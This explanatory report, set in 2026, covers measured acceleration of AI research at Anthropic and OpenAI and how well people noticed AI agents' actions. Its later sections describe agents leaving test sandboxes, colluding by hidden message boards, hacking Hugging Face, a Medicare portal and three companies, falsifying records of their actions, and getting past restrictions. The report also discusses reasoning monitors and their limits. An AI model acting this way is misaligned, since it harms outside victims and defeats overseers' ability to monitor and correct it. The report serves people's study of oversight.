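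OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. According to the trade publication Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. This can slow research, because an agent that gets stuck overnight has to wait until morning for help.

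OpenAI's researchers were using AI much more. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in June and $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. But the chart measures only spending on agents, which can rise even if the agents' ideas don't work.

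METR tested whether AI models could improve on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, on each further one-percent gain, mostly on ideas that failed. It then had six AI models try to beat the March 2026 record with a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4% at that rate. AI agents had made only small contributions so far, though the record was already highly optimized, which made quick gains hard to find.

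### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Starting in August 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to measure how much its AI research was speeding up, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR said the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 times the earlier rate.

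The main evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

Epoch's public index showed nothing similar. Part of the reason is that METR could include models Anthropic hadn't released. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, with only the public models one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. Anthropic's own estimate, made a little earlier without the newest internal models, was 1.7.

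The result also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. If the earlier scores were too low, the acceleration looks larger than it was.

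Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's other reasons for caution. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast.

METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, though it was very unsure of this. If the overall pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

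Hyperdimensional reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. METR had calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in Anthropic's private report. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. All these judgements fall well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so whether Anthropic crossed the threshold in July, in October or not at all can't be determined from the measurements.

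Some critics replied that spending on computing power, which was growing even faster than ability, seemed to be driving Anthropic's progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Compute growing at the same rate as before can explain steady progress, but not an acceleration. However, companies also use chips to run AI systems that do research. If those systems achieve more only because a company keeps buying more chips to run them, progress will slow when its purchases slow.

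METR's staff also found that most of the speed-up came from people using AI as an assistant, and saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He summarized METR as saying that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could rise further by default.

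### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

An intelligence explosion requires the pace of research to keep rising, so a company whose research doubles in speed and then stays at that speed is not having one. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his eight co-authors tried to estimate how close AI research was to a self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as one that continues even if the number of researchers, the stock of chips and other outside inputs stop growing. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for AI ability that goes to infinity in finite time.

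Their test multiplies three quantities:

1. how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, which is the r of the earlier growth models
2. how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch index
3. how many points AI gains when algorithms improve

As with Yudkowsky's multiplier k, the acceleration sustains itself only if the product is above 1.

For the first quantity, Cunningham and colleagues compare growth rates. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while research staff and the computing power for experiments also roughly tripled, so they set r at 1. For the third, they use the slope of Epoch's index against training compute, about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The threshold for the second quantity then follows:

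1 × (gain in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

Each point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that gain directly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. The product is then about 0.6, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself. To reach that threshold over the same 16 points, research effort would have needed to rise about twelvefold.

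A loop this weak can still speed up progress a great deal. In the model, if the product, s, stays below 1, feedback eventually multiplies the progress from hiring people and buying chips by at least 1 / (1 − s), which is 2 when s is 0.5 and 2.5 when s is 0.6. METR's finding of a doubled pace is therefore compatible with a loop that would die out if the company stopped growing.

Naam calculated in September 2026 that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and he expected progress to stay very fast without exploding. Much of the gap between his lower estimate and the economists' could come from the figure used for how much more productive AI makes researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and they also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With a gain of 1.4 times over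 the same 16 points, the product falls to 0.14, and the loop would have to be about seven times stronger to sustain itself.

Self-reports are a poor way to choose between these figures. METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions, and cited earlier research showing that people struggle to estimate such effects accurately. In informal polls that METR saw in October, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

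But the loop may be strengthening faster than the averages show. The October figure was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort had also doubled, that step would pass the economists' threshold as long as the new model scored less than about four and a half points higher. Effort almost certainly rose by less, because research needs more than labour. Still, the gain from the latest model matters more for future progress than the average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be larger. Two of them describe the calibration in METR's note as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

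Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would halve the total cost, but further work on it would save nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other half.

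*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. The robot quickly clears what it can reach, and people still have to pick the rest. A second robot of the same height wouldn't help much, but a taller one would. Patel draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same metaphor. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, he argues that AI research has a great deal of low-hanging fruit, and that AI advanced so quickly in mathematics by picking such fruit with enormous persistence.

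A loop could also accelerate in some kinds of work and not others. AI might get much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, including those used to improve algorithms, while its ability to run a business or choose a promising research question rises slowly. Economic figures would then show little of the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think this uneven acceleration is more likely in the near term than acceleration across all abilities.

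Garicano and Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of it has become more expensive and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising costs alone don't rule out an explosion, as the history of computer chips showed, but they do lower r. Naam had made a similar argument about costs, and had also seen no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's results have weakened his argument about acceleration, at least for one company, but don't rebut the one about costs.

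METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would stop progress over the following twelve months. It wasn't confident about this, having changed its mind several times during the investigation.

### How much time a steady rise leaves

According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the September 2026 paper by Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. Extrapolating the time horizons gives a similar result. If a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 doubled every four months, it would reach about 2,000 hours, or a working year, by July 2028. If it doubled every seven months, as METR first estimated, it would reach about 256 hours, or six working weeks. Both calculations keep the doubling time constant, whereas in an intelligence explosion it would keep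 getting shorter.

After METR's report, some people expected less time than that. thezvi writes that Christiano now sees a potential takeover by AI within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. thezvi puts the chance that an AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

Companies' public statements also suggested that AI research was speeding up. In *2027*, a personal blog, therandomarchivist reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin spoke in October of "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", and that OpenAI rated a new version of Astra "High" for self-improvement in November. These statements are evidence of what companies expect, but they don't include a measured rate.

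Bostrom, who in 2014 thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, finds some reassurance in how AI has developed so far. In *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, an interview with the Swiss news site Watson, he says that superintelligence is easier to take seriously when AI systems improve year after year. If a sudden scientific discovery had led to it, he says, people would have had much less time to prepare, and it would have been far harder to draw attention to the problem of making such systems share human values. He adds that following everything happening in AI is now a full-time job, or nearly one.

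## Whether people noticed and understood what AI systems were doing, 2025 and 2026

Following everything in AI may be close to a full-time job, as Bostrom says, but in 2026 even people who did it full time missed important events. AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, broke into outside computer systems several times that year. These break-ins were not part of an intelligence explosion, but they give some idea of how quickly people notice what AI systems are doing, how well they understand it and how they respond.

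### How long people took to find out

Three of the break-ins have fairly clear dates. The delays in the table run from the break-in itself.

| Break-in, 2026 | When it happened | Developer found out | Victim found out | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | 20 July, after 7 to 9 days | within days | 16 July (the attack) and 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) |
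| Australian Medicare statistics portal, by an OpenAI agent | 19 June | by 12 August, after up to 54 days | 11 September, after 84 days | 24 September, after 97 days |
| Three companies, by Google's Gemini | May | end of July, after two to three months | date unclear | by 19 September, after about four months |

OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws. Some of them left the test environment to look for ways to pass, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not yet know whose AI was behind it. According to its August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days after that, it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

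METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or about nine a minute. Someone who spent half a minute on each would need more than fourteen working weeks to read them all.

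But different people had also seen several warning signs, which nobody connected. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to another test in which agents were using a message board. They saw no need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the attack. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents still hadn't realised how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

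The Medicare case took much longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal early on 19 June, according to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It then spent about four weeks on what it called "validating and investigating the facts" before emailing the agency that runs the portal, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

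Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI sent the email to a public inbox that staff checked only once a day. Staff saw it a day and a half later, on a Friday, and began testing the claim on Monday. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Australia's security agencies hadn't detected the break-in, and that the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September. The agent had not accessed any personal information.

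Gemini's break-ins happened during a test by Irregular, a security firm that had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Irregular told Google about them at the end of July, after learning of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google says it made sure the three companies knew, and that Gemini stopped once it identified them as real. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google made no public announcement because it thought its safety checks had worked. The public found out only when the *Wall Street Journal* ran the story. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google had been one of the only AI labs not to disclose a security lapse.

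The agents worked quickly, but most of these delays had ordinary causes. Staff misjudged an alert, nobody checked old records for weeks, and an email waited over a weekend. Better procedures could shorten these delays. However, the table includes only break-ins that somebody eventually found, and nobody knows how many similar incidents remain undiscovered in the records. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

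Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, was more sceptical in a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. He said it was false that the agents "broke out", and blamed OpenAI for designing and running the test badly. His criticism has some merit, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, but the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws. Even if this was just a badly run test, OpenAI took a week to realise that it had led to an attack on another company.

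People noticed improvements in AI's abilities much sooner, because companies usually publish test results when they release a model, but they still tended to expect too little progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an average probability of 8.6% to an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, close to Christiano's figure in his bet with Yudkowsky. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave it 2.3%. In 2026 the institute reported that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. People who underestimate progress can still see each advance when it arrives, but they will probably start preparing for it too late.

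### More code than people can review

Even when people know that an AI has done something, they may not have time to examine it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double engineers' output within a year by using AI. The study used records of 196,212 code changes proposed by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

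The developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each person's output before and after. To account for other causes, such as pressure from management, they also compared these developers with coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. The average active developer made 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Their main estimate is that AI itself multiplied output by 1.46, but they couldn't establish this firmly because developers chose when and how much to use it.

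Reviewing didn't keep up with writing:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes, with early 2025 as 100 | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing them, with early 2025 as 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 changes at the company had no human review. By April 2026, the company was producing 310 changes for every 100 it had produced in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. Reviewers were commenting on more changes, about 65 for every 39 before, but there was far more to read, and the typical change was also longer. By then, AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

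The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, so there is no sign that quality suddenly collapsed. AI reviewers may have caught most of the serious mistakes. But He and colleagues point out that their measures don't cover defects, outages or code that will be hard to maintain later. The company gave its engineers unlimited use of AI tools, so other firms may not have reached this point yet.

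In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that one author can now generate more plausible-looking papers in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects that AI will eventually both write and review papers.

### Checking work without reading all of it

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize problems. At one week per manuscript, a mathematician would need nearly fourteen years to check them all. Many came with a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

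When an AI writes a formal proof, it states the theorem and every step of the argument in a precise language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by a short list of accepted rules. The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails, no matter how long the proof is or who wrote it, so people can be confident that the theorem is true without reading the proof.

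People who use Lean to check a proof still have to read the theorem. This can save them a lot of work, since Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and Andrew Wiles's proof takes up more than a hundred pages. But the formal statement has to mean what people think it means. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 minus 5 is 0, because those numbers don't include −2. A formal theorem that involves subtraction might therefore claim something different from its English version. The more new definitions a theorem uses, the more people have to check by hand. They also have to trust the kernel, the part of Lean that checks the proof, but it is small enough for specialists to examine, and people can also run the proof through a second checker written by someone else.

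Mathematicians don't learn from a formal proof why a theorem is true or what to do with it, so they could end up with a large collection of correct results that nobody understands. Formal proof also works only for claims that people can state exactly, and nobody knows how to write "this new model will not deceive its users" as a theorem.

For most other work, the alternative is to have one AI check another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. The study found that 81.8% of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct. But the AI reviewers overlapped much more than people did, making the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers.

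A second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one missed. Suppose each reviewer overlooks a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. Three reviewers who make mistakes independently will all miss it only 0.8% of the time, but three who share the same blind spot will all miss it 20% of the time, and adding more reviewers with that blind spot won't help. An AI that reviews work by a closely related AI may well share its blind spots.

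The AI conference AAAI tried using AI to review its submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful, while 20.2% did not. Nearly half thought the AI had missed something that a human reviewer would probably have caught.

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack also had to rely on AI. Hugging Face used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried the leading commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked its requests, so it ran an openly available Chinese model on its own computers. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts, and had to leave much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". The team misread one recurring name on the message board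 as a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent.

### Reading an AI's reasoning

METR could still learn a lot about why the agents acted as they did, because today's models usually write out their reasoning before they act. One agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Many noted that the attack was outside their assigned task, then gave reasons for joining in anyway.

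The evidence was readable, but nobody read it in time. OpenAI later ran the monitoring system from its commercial products on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI now plans to monitor the written reasoning of its research models more closely. A second AI can scan all of this reasoning and pass anything suspicious to a person, so the volume need not be a problem.

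Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only as long as that reasoning is clear and reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. If models get better at falsifying records, or their reasoning becomes harder to read, faster monitoring won't be enough for people to understand what they are doing.

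### Pauses and calls to slow down

OpenAI responded quickly once it knew what had happened. On 20 July it blocked the test that had led to the attack, and within hours its staff disabled 311 software repositories that agents were using to pass messages. By 23 July they believed they had shut down everything that used the family of models involved, but on 29 July they found one more copy running.

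Larger pauses followed. In August OpenAI said it had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused again, after an agent in a training run got past restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. This time it stopped all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Reuters, it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

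These pauses show that developers can still stop, even when it costs them money and they have strong competitors. That counts against the idea that competition already makes slowing down impossible.

But OpenAI did all of this after the attack. On 25 July, four weeks after the alert of 27 June, it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. If AI's abilities double every four months, they grow by about 17% in four weeks. If they double every week, as they might in an intelligence explosion, they grow sixteenfold. It also helped OpenAI that Hugging Face noticed the attack and made it public.

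The attack surprised even one of its investigators, who calls it a major warning shot that might be the last in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Companies that wait for such warnings are relying on AI systems to fail visibly and fairly harmlessly before they fail badly. A system that hid its intentions until it could succeed, like the one Yudkowsky described to Christiano in 2021, might never give such a warning.

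The pauses were also short and voluntary, and covered only some of the work. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it lifted the hold on its largest training run. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, over a period that included the months in which Anthropic paused some of its training.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a more lasting slowdown on 12 September in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

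- place outside evaluators inside AI companies
- get the industry to coordinate how fast it moves
- get governments to cooperate worldwide

Anthropic committed only to the first of these steps, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. Outside evaluators would help people notice and understand what is happening, but they wouldn't slow anything down by themselves. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and ETV Bharat reports that President Trump rejected limits because he was more worried about losing America's lead over China. In February, Anthropic had weakened its own policy and no longer promised to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

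### Whether the change would feel gradual

Some writers reject the idea of a sudden break because people living through an enormous change mostly experience it one day at a time. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, whom Alan Jacobs quotes in The New Atlantis, goes furthest. He writes that the singularity has already happened, that it was the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. In that period technology grew quickly and unpredictably, railways and telegraphs overcame old limits of distance, and people built vast, inhuman systems for processing information, by which he means markets and bureaucracies.

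Jacobs admires the passage but replies that a singularity we could fail to notice can't be the one its believers hope for. He writes, "The unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all." An eschaton is the end of the world as religions imagine it.

That is a good reply to people who are waiting for a dramatic event, but it doesn't show that a change has to be noticed to matter. The emergence of humanity would fail Jacobs's test, since brains grew far too slowly for anyone to notice. People in the nineteenth century did notice the railways and factories, even if nobody called them a singularity. They argued about these changes for decades and had time to pass factory laws and form trade unions.

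Shalizi's comparison therefore shows that people can adapt to an immense change when it lasts a century, but it is weaker evidence about one that lasts a few years. A reader also reminded Jacobs that Vinge regarded superhuman intelligence as the essential part of the singularity. Markets and bureaucracies may do things that no single person could, but they rely on human minds and can't move much faster than the people in them.

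In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, Altman wrote that the takeoff had already started, and that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. He wrote that people get used to each new ability and soon expect the next one. He argued that exponential progress looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back, but "it's one smooth curve".

In any steady exponential, no year stands out. If AI's abilities double every year, people will always see a doubling ahead and a halving behind. But in an intelligence explosion each doubling takes less time than the last, so later years would feel different from earlier ones. Altman wrote that the pace would obviously be quite different if AI could do a decade of research in a year or a month. A change can also feel gentle while people are losing track of it, as in the snowfall image attributed to Yudkowsky. Fifteen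 months after the essay, Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products built on those methods, and the time people and organisations take to adopt the products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and think this will give institutions time to adapt.

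He and colleagues' results partly support them. Even with unlimited AI tools and a clear order from its leaders, the company took ten months to double its output. Using AI raised output by about 44% in newer code but only about 12% in code from before 2022, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Most organisations have a lot of old systems, and many organisations are much more cautious than this company. However, by the time output had doubled, people had already stopped reviewing nearly a third of the changes, so slow adoption didn't mean human oversight kept up.

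Slow adoption of AI gave the victims of the break-ins no extra time. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and an internal agent also broke into the Medicare portal. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had adopted these systems. Slow adoption protects people from harm caused by using a product, but not from a system that acts on the outside world while its developer is still testing it.

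Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary precautions would have dealt with the problem. OpenAI's later tests partly support this. In those tests, a model could be more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. OpenAI already used those precautions in its products in July, but hadn't applied them to the more capable research model it was testing.
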